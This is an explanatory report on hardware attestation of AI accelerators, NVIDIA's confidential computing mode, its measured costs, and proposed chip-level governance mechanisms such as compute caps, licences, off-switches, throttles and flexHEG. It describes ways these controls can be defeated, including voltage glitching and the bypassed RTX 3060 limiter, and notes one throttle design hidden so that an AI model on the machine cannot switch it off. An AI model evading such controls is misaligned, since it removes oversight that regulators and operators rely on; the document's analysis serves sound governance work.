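# Hardware attestation of safety settings on AI chips, and modes that owners can unlock

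## What is attestation, and what would it say about an AI chip's safety settings?

Attestation is a process in which a device produces a signed report of its own identity and state that a remote party can check. In an AI data centre, the device is usually an accelerator, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). The report covers details such as which chip it is, which firmware it loaded (the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions) and which protections are on. Commercial GPUs, including NVIDIA's, already produce reports about their own security. Some governance proposals would also have chips report or enforce limits on their use, such as a cap on computing power or a licence to operate. Those limits are mostly still proposals.

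Suppose a company rents out several thousand GPUs, and a hospital wants to process patient records on them. The operator tells the hospital, and later a regulator, that every GPU runs the manufacturer's approved firmware with its memory protections on. Neither can inspect the machines, and a visit wouldn't reveal the firmware or its settings. A diagnostic printout wouldn't settle the question either, because the operator controls the computer that produces it. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which an acquaintance agrees to run someone's program in a protected environment and then reports that he has done so. The program's owner asked for protection because they didn't trust him, so his report is weak evidence. Attestation is meant to replace the operator's assurance with data that the operator can pass on but cannot forge.

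### The cryptography behind a report

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a firmware image of many megabytes. A measurement is a hash of firmware, code or settings that a device records before they take effect. The manufacturer can publish the hash of its released firmware as a reference value, and the firmware can then be checked by comparing the device's measurement with that value.

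Anyone can copy a published number, though, so the measurement needs a signature. The device signs data with a private key that it never discloses, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard, gives two purposes for signatures: detecting unauthorised changes to the data and authenticating the signer. The recipient can also show the signed data to a third party as evidence of who signed it, so the hospital could hand a report to the regulator without asking the regulator to take its word.

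A public key is only a number, so the hospital needs evidence that it belongs to a real GPU and not to a program on the operator's laptop. That evidence is a certificate, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given device. In a typical design, the manufacturer fixes a unique device identity key in each chip at the factory and signs a certificate for the key's public half. The device identity key then certifies an attestation key, which signs the reports. The hospital needs only the manufacturer's public key in advance, and can then use it to check the chain of signatures down to the report.

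Each program in the chain measures the next, but nothing measures the first layer, which is called the root of trust. It consists of the hardware and fixed code whose correct behaviour everything later in the chain depends on. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334. They use "root of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. A flaw in the root of trust can make a report false even though every signature on it is valid.

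An operator could still cheat easily by reusing an old report. Suppose a GPU runs approved firmware on Monday and signs a report. On Tuesday, the operator could load something else and send Monday's report again, with its signatures intact. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, and accepts only a report that includes it in the signed data. Monday's report would fail this check because it was signed before the verifier sent Tuesday's nonce.

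A nonce proves less than people tend to assume. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it shows that the device signed after the nonce existed, but the device may have taken the measurement long before. To know that a measured value is recent, the checking side needs

(time of checking − time the nonce went out) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < the longest acceptable age.

The first bracket uses only the checker's clock and the second only the device's, so nobody has to synchronise the two, but the checker has to trust the device for the second. If a GPU measured its firmware at start-up thirty days ago and answers a nonce in two seconds, the report is two seconds old but the measurement is thirty days old. The gap matters only if someone could have altered the running firmware in the meantime. The state can also change just after the device signs the report, and no nonce can prevent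 that.

Timestamps are an alternative, but they need a clock that the device can trust, and many protected environments have no such clock inside them.

### Roles and a typical exchange

RFC 9334 describes attestation through roles, so that the same terms apply to a phone, a router or a GPU. The RFC calls the attestation report "evidence".

| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the report | The GPU |
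| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign | The GPU's manufacturer, through certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved versions | Usually the manufacturer again |
| Verifier | Checks the report against endorsements, reference values and a policy | A service that the manufacturer, the hospital or a third party runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The hospital, or the regulator |

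One organisation can fill several roles. A manufacturer that vouches for the chip, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier fills three of the five, and the hospital then trusts that one company for nearly everything. In the architecture, the verifier and the relying party also each have an owner, who writes the policy they apply. The owners exercise much of the judgement when they write those policies, for instance in deciding whether last year's firmware still passes.

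The part of the attester that takes measurements has to be isolated from the part it measures. Otherwise, bad firmware could falsify its own measurements.

With a nonce, and with the hospital passing messages between the GPU and the verifier, an exchange runs like this:

1. The hospital asks the verifier for a nonce, and the verifier generates one and notes the time.
2. The hospital sends the nonce to the GPU, through the operator's network.
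3. The GPU collects its measurements and settings, adds the nonce, and signs the whole with its attestation key.
4. The GPU returns the report, with its certificates, to the hospital, which forwards it without having to interpret it.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's key and checks that nobody has revoked them. It then checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
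6. The verifier signs a result. The hospital applies its own policy to that result and either releases the patient records or withholds them.

The last step is easy to neglect. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardises much of this technology, warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody looks. Something of value has to depend on the result. For the hospital, that is its data. A regulator would need an equivalent, such as permission to operate.

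RFC 9334 calls this arrangement the background-check model, because it resembles an employer contacting a candidate's former employers. In the RFC's passport model, the device itself sends its report to the verifier, keeps the signed result and shows it to any relying party that asks. That might suit an operator with many customers, but the result can go out of date while the device still holds it.

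### Secure boot and measured boot

Attestation does not stop a GPU from loading bad firmware, because recording code and refusing to run it are separate mechanisms. *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (Yao and Zimmer, 2021) explains the difference for UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts most PCs and servers. Under secure boot, each stage verifies the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. Under measured boot, each stage records the hash of the next in a protected place for someone to check later, then runs it whether or not anyone has approved it.

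On a server, secure boot uses an allow list and a deny list. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), a program runs only if it matches the allow list and not the deny list. The server enforces this locally.

Measured boot usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with special registers that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choosing. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains that, to extend a register, the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the two together and stores the result.

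new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. Each stage measures the next before handing over control, so a malicious program is measured before it runs and cannot erase that record afterward.

People confuse secure boot with TPM attestation, but either can run without the other. The NSA guidance warns administrators not to assume that secure boot is active because a machine uses TPM attestation. Secure boot cannot attest its own state to an outside verifier. The verifier learns that state only if a signed report includes the TPM's record of the secure boot configuration and the verifier's policy checks it. The machine's own status display can also be wrong. BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, left machines indicating that secure boot was active and enforcing when it no longer was.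 A measurement would presumably have recorded the flawed bootloader, but because that bootloader was a genuine product, only a verifier that already knew of the flaw would have rejected it.

Microsoft combines the two in its Azure cloud. Before a host machine can access customer data, a Host Attestation Service compares the machine's start-up record with a policy. Among other things, the policy requires that secure boot is on, that the lists of trusted and revoked software have the right hashes, and that debugging, which can give unrestricted access to memory, is off. If a host fails, Microsoft blocks its communications and investigates before letting it rejoin. Azure uses this attestation of settings routinely, but Microsoft is both the relying party and the operator of the machines. The hospital is in a weaker position because it sees little of the supply chain and software pipeline that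 those checks depend on.

### Genuine chip, known state, safe work

An operator that says its AI chips are "attested" may be making any of three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The certificates show that a chip is genuine, provided that the manufacturer kept its keys safe and nobody has extracted the chip's own. But they don't show that the report came from the GPU that will handle the hospital's records, because any healthy chip of the same model, in any building, could pass the same test. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every sound laptop from the same maker. The remedy is to check the identity of the individual device, such as its serial number, as well as its make.

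If a chip's measurements match the reference values, they show that the chip loaded a particular version of its software. People still have to examine that version to find out whether it is any good. The Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. If a government compelled a cloud company to install compromised firmware, a customer who saw only an unexplained hash would learn nothing from it. Publishing the software, along with a log that nobody can rewrite undetected, makes secret substitution harder but doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

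Approved firmware and enabled protections do not show that the work done on a chip was safe. A GPU with approved firmware and every protection on will run an AI model with careful safeguards, but it will also run a copy of the model from which someone has removed them. Measurement can cover more than firmware. In Bursell's account, the processor hashes everything in a trusted execution environment (TEE), including the application. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data are shielded from the rest of the machine. The hash identifies the program but does not show how it will respond to a dangerous request.

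Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, distinguishes existing uses of attestation from proposed ones. Devices can already show, for example, that they are real NVIDIA chips with the latest security updates, and confidential computing (the use of attested TEEs) can show what code runs inside the protected area. Aarne suggests that these techniques might in future help show that an operator has deployed a particular model with particular safeguards, but this would require more research and standards that do not yet exist.

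RFC 9334 allows a verifier to combine all of this into a single yes or no. A relying party that receives only the "yes" cannot tell which of the claims it covers without reading the policy the verifier used.

### Outsiders and owners

Attestation depends on a restriction that computer owners do not usually accept. Birkholz and colleagues state that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to modify or extract the keys that sign its reports, because the owner could then forge the reports. One of their examples is a manufacturer that sells devices containing a machine-learning model and wants to keep the model secret, possibly even from the customers who bought the devices.

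Secure boot on ordinary computers is meant to restrict start-up software to what the system's owner trusts, according to the NSA, and owners can replace the default lists of what to trust. GPU owners have ordinary reasons to want the same control, such as repairing a machine, studying it, or running firmware that the manufacturer never approved. They also bear the loss when attestation goes wrong. The Trusted Computing Group notes that one bad signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned.

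The hospital and the regulator want settings that the operator cannot misreport, and the operator wants control of machines it has paid for. These demands may conflict less than they seem to. To trust a report, outsiders need the owner locked out of the signing key and the code that measures the settings, but not the rest of the chip. An owner-unlockable mode lets the owner switch protections off by a documented procedure. In principle, it could leave those two parts locked and let the report show that the protections are off. It is much less clear whether real chips can keep those parts isolated from an owner with physical possession and plenty of time, or whether a regulator who wanted a limit enforced would accept an accurate report that it had been removed.

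## Which safety settings can an AI chip have today, and which are only proposed?

The settings that operators can switch on in commercial GPUs today mostly protect data from other people. Most governance proposals aim to limit what the operator may do with the chip, but these limits exist only as designs, simulations and early prototypes.

### What changes when confidential computing is on

NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company calls the mode CC-On and the ordinary state CC-Off. NVIDIA publishes overviews of the mode but few specifications, and much of the software is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) from IBM Research and Ohio State University therefore worked out the mode's structure by recording how NVIDIA's driver communicates with an H100 and comparing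 the results with the company's patents.

With CC-Off, whoever administers the host server can read the GPU's memory, and can read and change its control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings. The operator's staff could therefore read the hospital's patient records. CC-On is designed for a host that may be hostile. It works only alongside a confidential virtual machine, a TEE on the server's main processor, and the hospital's software runs inside the area that CC-On and the virtual machine protect together.

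The GPU reserves a protected region of its memory. Data there is unencrypted because the chip has to compute on it, but the hardware blocks the host from reading it. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used this region, any attempt to reach memory outside it causes a fault, so a program can't copy the data to where the host could read it.

Data still travels between the main processor and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, which the operator could tap. In CC-On mode, the sender encrypts or signs the data and puts it in a shared buffer, and the receiver collects it and then decrypts or checks it. An H100 uses 44 keys for this, all derived from one secret that the driver and the GPU agree on at start-up.

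CC-On also limits performance measurement on the GPU. NVIDIA's profiling tools, which normally read the chip's performance counters, stop tracing the chip's work, and its fine-grained timers become unreliable. NVIDIA did this deliberately because timings can leak information about protected data. Engineers who need the measurements have to use a separate debugging mode.

Finally, a firewall blocks most of the host's access to registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by using a program to read an H100's entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, in both modes. With CC-Off, 7.94% of the reads (roughly 333,000) returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With CC-On, only 1,042 reads (0.02%) returned a non-zero value, while 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error.

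The count of 1,042 readable registers is probably a minimum. The firewall returns zero for a blocked register, so a readable register that contains zero looks the same as a blocked one. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which of them the host can still change. Some access has to remain for managing the server, but NVIDIA has not documented what these registers do, and the team asked the company to explain why they need to stay exposed.

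The encryption also had gaps. The driver's commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but most of the bookkeeping data around them was not. A hostile host could follow the commands' progress and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. The mode is not meant to stop an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the circuits.

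The operator chooses the mode, so CC-On does not restrict an operator who prefers to leave it off. A new setting takes effect at the next reset, and the GPU can delete its session keys and wipe its memory before the host regains access. Before sending any records, the hospital can use attestation to check which mode the operator chose.

### What CC-On costs

An operator has little reason to offer CC-On if it halves the machine's speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on the generation after Hopper. They ran each workload in both modes on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same GPUs and disks. Only the GPUs' mode and the type of virtual machine changed, so the figures also include the slowdown from protecting the main processor.

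| Workload | Cost of CC-On |
|---|---|
| Running a language model on 1 GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Running a large model on 4 GPUs, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| The same model on 8 GPUs, tuned software | about 3% |
| Running a small model on 1 GPU, software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Training on 8 GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 10–13% |
| Training on 8 GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |

The computation itself hardly slows down. The cost arises when commands or data cross an encrypted boundary. Handing the GPU one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds with CC-Off and 15.7 with CC-On. In one widely used serving program, each step of text generation involved about 185 of these hand-overs, which predicts

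185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

of extra time per step. The measured figure was 2.28. Software can remove most of this by bundling the hand-overs together.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. The GPU normally sends each new piece of text back to the main processor while it starts on the next, but with CC-On it had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, and the loss almost disappeared. Their fix is not yet standard in the main serving programs, so an operator who uses CC-On with ordinary software may see a loss closer to 34–39%.

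Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up. Encrypting it reduced bandwidth by about 10% in the group exchanges that large models rely on, which are frequent in training. Performance also drops more for short answers than for long ones. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the mode appears to slow work only slightly, but the paired design makes the numbers fairly easy for someone else to check. They assumed the mode was secure, and they did not measure work spread over several servers, which may well be slower because CC-On blocks the direct path between a network card and GPU memory.

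### A limit NVIDIA once shipped

A governance limit would restrain a chip's owner, unlike CC-On, which protects a customer from the operator. NVIDIA has already sold GPUs with a limit on their owners. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. The company said that the driver, chip and firmware checked one another to prevent the limiter's removal. A month later it accidentally published a test driver without the limiter. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards, and that September Ethereum stopped using mining. The limiter had to recognise a workload that the cards' owners had a daily financial reason to disguise, and a chip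 that tried to recognise forbidden AI training would have the same problem.

### How ready the proposed limits are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the proposals into 20 mechanisms and rates each on a four-point scale, condensed from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use. "Currently deployable" (levels 7–9) means that a production system or functional prototype exists. "Near-term" (4–6) means that engineering work remains but no basic research. "Requires R&D" (2–3) covers technically plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" (1) covers concepts with no clear way to build them. Ansari based the ratings on published documents and took the more cautious view where they disagreed.

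All the measures rated currently deployable operate outside the chip, including site inspections, cloud billing records, power monitoring and export controls. The proposed limits on the chip itself are rated less deployable.

| Proposed setting | What a report could include | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Compute meter or cap | Operations performed, the cap, the amount left | Requires R&D |
| Interconnection limit | Which chips may exchange data, and how fast | Speculative on the chip, near-term for limits outside it |
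| Operating licence enforced by hardware | Expiry date or remaining allowance | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switch | Whether the chip is currently authorised | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG guarantee processor | Whether a workload met an agreed rule | Requires R&D |

Ansari's "requires R&D" rating for the attestation of AI workloads through TEEs may already be a little harsh. Ansari gave it partly because GPU confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid ran it across eight. That weakens the objection about scale but doesn't remove it, because the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers.

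### Meters, caps and limits on connection

A compute meter would count the floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic of AI) that a chip performs. A cap would stop or slow the chip at a set total. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which each chip receives a finite budget of FLOPs and must request more from an outside authority when the budget runs out.

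The cheapest way to build a meter would be to adapt a chip's existing counters, which on an H100 track measures including FLOPs, memory accesses and power use. Ansari considers an adapted meter the weakest design against a determined owner, because the counters are accessible through firmware and NVIDIA built them for debugging. Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built metering, which would then take about four more years to reach enough of the chips in use.

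Even an accurate count of a chip's operations is hard to interpret. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. If a developer spreads a 10²⁵-FLOP training run evenly over 10,000 chips, each chip performs 10²¹ FLOPs, and a chip that answers customers' questions for long enough will reach the same count. To tell the two apart, a regulator would have to combine reports from many chips or know what each chip was computing. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold.

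Limits on interconnection target large training runs, which need chips that exchange data quickly. In one version, chips could communicate at full speed within an approved group, but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with any chip outside it. NVLink, which connects an H100 to neighbouring GPUs, carries about 900 gigabytes per second. An attestation report could list the approved group and the speed limit.

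*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how encryption could prevent unapproved chips from reading the data a chip sends. Each chip would encrypt its outgoing data and give the key only to approved chips. According to the paper, NVIDIA had suggested that encrypted NVLink might be possible on Blackwell but had published no details. The Blackwell benchmark has since measured encrypted NVLink in operation, but the rule limiting keys to approved chips is still only a proposal.

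The bigger doubt is whether bandwidth limits would still prevent frontier training. Ansari cites companies that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest ones. No published analysis gives a bandwidth limit that would block frontier training and still leave scientific computing usable.

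### Licences and off-switches

An operating licence is a signed permission to use a chip for a limited time or amount of work. One earlier proposal would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Ansari notes that the proposal resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

Manufacturers might be able to add a licence requirement to existing accelerators through new firmware. Petrie and Aarne consider this one of the faster options, but warn that an attacker with physical access to the chip could defeat it. Disturbing the supply voltage at a precise moment can make a chip skip the signature check on its firmware, and it will then run a version that doesn't require a licence.

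Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that would be much harder to bypass. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would control some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would work as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, and the chip's owner forwards it to whoever authorises use.
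2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

This reverses the attestation exchange, so the chip sends the challenge and the outside party signs the answer. The block needs only the authoriser's public key, so it contains no secret for an owner to extract. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie uses expiring permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

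A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against attackers who infer secrets from power use. Experience with smartcards suggests that this protection takes considerable space.

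If each block needed a new licence twice a day, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion licences a day. The authoriser's private key would also become extremely valuable, since a thief could use it to issue unlimited licences and its permanent loss would leave every chip disabled. Petrie recommends storing backups in different places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key. Deciding who those parties should be is probably harder than setting up these protections.

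An off-switch works even if nobody reads a report, because an unlicensed chip stops. Attestation would also let a regulator check that the blocks are present and which authoriser's key they accept.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that would slow a GPU by adjustable amounts, rather than switch it between only two settings. They would restrict the GPU's fast on-chip memory while it runs, for example by shrinking the space available or delaying each access. Less space mainly slows the stage in which a model reads a prompt, while longer delays mainly slow the stage in which it writes the answer. Cutting a resource to one-eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The added circuitry was small, and speeds settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond.

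All of these results come from a simulated A100, an older NVIDIA chip. Ma and colleagues hide the controls from all software so that an AI model running on the machine cannot switch them off. A report could therefore include the current throttle level only if designers added a protected way to read it.

### The flexHEG guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are meant to apply rules to what a chip is computing, whereas a licence controls only whether the chip runs and a throttle only how fast. In the design that Petrie and Aarne wrote for ARIA, a British research funding agency, a small guarantee processor monitors an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

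In the strongest version, the guarantee processor connects to an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The interlock can record or block whatever passes through, and it encrypts what leaves the enclosure. Because it observes inputs and outputs, inspectors have less need to trust the accelerator's internal design, which manufacturers keep secret. The guarantee processor could be open source.

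Suppose two governments agree that no training run will exceed a certain size. The guarantee processors would track data moving between chips and count the operations in the whole run, which a simple meter on each chip cannot do. They could then sign a certificate that the run stayed under the limit, without revealing the model or its training data. The governments could later change the rule, but only if everyone whose consent the system requires agreed.

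If a developer only wants to prove what its chips did in the past, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough, provided that someone inspects it. A promise about what the chips will do in the future needs a stronger enclosure, because an owner could otherwise open it, disable the rules and keep using the chips. Petrie and Aarne would have the enclosure destroy the accelerator if someone opened it, for instance with a surge of high voltage. They doubt that even the best existing enclosures would stop a national intelligence agency.

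Choosing where to put the interlock involves a difficult compromise. Close to an H100's main memory, it would have to handle about 3,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 on the PCIe route to the wider network. This makes the network card an attractive location, and a third party might be able to replace the card without the chip manufacturer's help. But an interlock there couldn't directly monitor what GPUs in the same server send each other over NVLink. It could try to read the GPU's memory instead, but NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks outside devices from doing so. NVIDIA would have to change that mode for a chip to protect the hospital's records from the operator while letting this kind of guarantee processor inspect its memory.

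Building the whole system into new chips would avoid some of these problems but take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with flexHEG would displace those without it in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which explains their interest in parts that can be added to existing machines. The prototype they mention is much simpler than the full design and works from measurements of the accelerator's power use.

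## How does a GPU produce a signed report of its settings?

An NVIDIA H100 can sign an attestation report that includes whether the operator chose CC-On. Before the hospital sends any patient records, software in its confidential virtual machine can request this report and check it against values that NVIDIA publishes. The GPU signs the report with a key it derives each time it starts, partly from measurements of its own firmware and settings.

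### From power-on to running firmware

The operator has to choose the mode before the GPU starts. In the talk *Hopper Confidential Computing*, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), from NVIDIA and Microsoft, explain that the server writes the choice to a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resets the GPU. As it starts, the GPU turns on its firewall against the host before opening the PCIe connection.

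Secure boot then runs through a chain of small processors. An NVIDIA engineer gave their order on the company's developer forum, in a thread titled *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*

| Processor | What it checks |
|---|---|
| External root of trust, a separate chip on some boards | The firmware of the FSP |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Its own firmware again, then the first part of the GSP's firmware |
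| GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU | The rest of its own firmware, then apparently the firmware of SEC2 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Commands and data from the customer's virtual machine |

Where the external chip is present, it checks the FSP's firmware, and read-only code built into the FSP repeats the check. According to the engineer, both checks exist because the external chip controls the board's flash memory, including any update to the firmware stored there. The chip can also attest to itself and to the contents of that memory through a management connection that bypasses the server's main processor.

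The GSP's firmware isn't stored on the GPU. It comes with NVIDIA's driver, the software that operates the GPU, so NVIDIA can update it without rewriting the card's flash memory. In CC-On mode the driver runs inside the hospital's virtual machine. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's start-up sequence and found these steps:

1. The driver puts two firmware images in ordinary server memory, which the host can alter. One is a small program that NVIDIA calls First Mutable Code, and the other is the GSP's main firmware.
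2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of the small program, its hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the program and verifies the signature on the copy.
4. The First Mutable Code copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.

The image has to be copied before it is checked, because otherwise the host could swap it after it passed. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same exchange and adds that the driver first waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot.

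The hospital could still be exposed even if all of this works. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier paper by the same team, that firmware with a genuine signature may contain a known flaw. The host can also set the wrong mode. In either case the GPU would start normally, and the hospital would need the attestation report to detect the problem.

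### An encrypted session with the GPU

The driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU under an industry standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The driver sends requests and the GSP answers them. Every message passes through hardware that the operator controls, so the driver and the GPU need a way to agree on a secret even if someone is listening. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, according to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

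In the textbook version, both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The GPU picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same result:

(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

With p = 23 and g = 5, a driver that picks 3 sends 10, a GPU that picks 7 sends 17, and both calculate 14. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 17. Finding the secrets from them is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it at the sizes real systems use.

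A hostile host could pose as the GPU and carry out the exchange with the driver, so the driver also needs evidence of the GPU's identity. SPDM has other messages for this, which carry the GPU's certificates and signed measurements.

The 44 session keys come from this shared secret. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, an H100 in this mode accepts the driver only once per start-up and locks when the driver exits. If the host shut down the hospital's virtual machine, it would have to reset the GPU before attaching it to one of its own, and the reset wipes the data.

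### How firmware becomes part of the signing key

NVIDIA burns each H100's device identity key into fuses, tiny components that a manufacturer can set permanently. According to NVIDIA, the key uses 384-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. The GPU derives its attestation key at start-up by combining a secret in its fuses with measurements.

The general scheme is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard. Starting from a secret that only the chip's fixed code can read, each stage prepares a secret for the next:

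next secret = KDF(current secret, measurement of the next stage)

attestation key pair = KeyGen(next secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation whose output looks random. KeyGen turns a secret into a key pair and always gives the same pair for the same secret. The earlier stage then blocks access to its own secret and passes only the new one to the later stage, which cannot use it to recover the earlier secret.

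Suppose the chip derives attestation key K(A) for an approved firmware image A, and someone changes one bit of the image to make B. The hashes differ, so the KDF produces a different secret and KeyGen produces a different key, K(B). Firmware B never receives K(A) and cannot calculate it without the chip's original secret. So even if secure boot failed and let B run, B could not sign with K(A).

But the chip can still certify the new key. On an H100, the device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so B might present a valid certificate with a report that falsely lists A's measurements. To address this, DICE puts a firmware identifier, which is a hash of the measured code, in the certificate before that code runs. NVIDIA's list of verification results, *GPU Claims*, includes a check that the identifier in the certificate matches the report. B's certificate would contain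 B's identifier, so the false report would fail this check.

A customer could also issue the certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, gives the example of a tenant who leases a device from a data centre operator. The tenant certifies a key that depends on both the firmware and the owner's configuration. If the operator later changes that configuration, the device derives a different key, and the tenant's certificate stops working without anyone having to notice the change or revoke the certificate.

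It isn't settled which measurements go into an H100's key. The earlier paper by Gu and colleagues describes measurements of security fuses, while their later one describes firmware measurements mixed with the fused secret. Both could be right, since the firmware identifier in the certificate suggests that firmware is included, and DICE would allow fuse settings as well. Including the fuses would be useful because they control things like whether debugging is possible. Two otherwise identical chips with different debug fuses would then derive different keys, even if they had the same secret.

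### What the attestation report contains

An H100 report has 64 records. Each has a label for the type of measurement, a size and a hash. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware in the card's flash memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud divide the contents into groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Settings fixed at the factory | Fuses for debugging, firmware revocation and confidential computing |
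| Firmware in flash memory | VBIOS programs and start-up data |
| Firmware supplied with the driver | Programs for the GPU's security processors |
| Start-up configuration | PCIe firewall, state of the debug connections |
| Settings made by trusted GPU software | Production or development policy, separation between TEEs |
| Changing software state | Settings that drivers and other software program |
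| Unhashed information | Software versions, size of secure memory, event log |

The report also records which mode the GPU is in: off, on or the developer mode that NVIDIA calls CC-DevTools.

As on a TPM, the GPU keeps measurements in registers that software can extend. Some measurements stay fixed for the session, while others can change after start-up. The hospital can request a new report at any time, so it may detect changes made after the first check.

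Despite their name, the "driver" measurements in NVIDIA's attestation cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply on NVIDIA's forum. The reply was to a developer who described in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* how he had modified the driver's code, loaded it and found that attestation still passed. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself, which runs on the main processor and needs a separate report from there. Because the driver holds the session keys, a tampered driver could leak them while the GPU's own report showed nothing wrong.

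### Checking the report

The verifier in the hospital's virtual machine starts with five certificates:

attestation → device identity → provisioner → model → root

The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the rest. The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs for individual chips. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and substitutes its own copy, since a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root with a matching chain beneath it. Gu and colleagues describe the rest of the process:

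1. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root. It also asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
2. It obtains the report from the GPU and checks the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate.
3. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions in the report and downloads the manifest for each.
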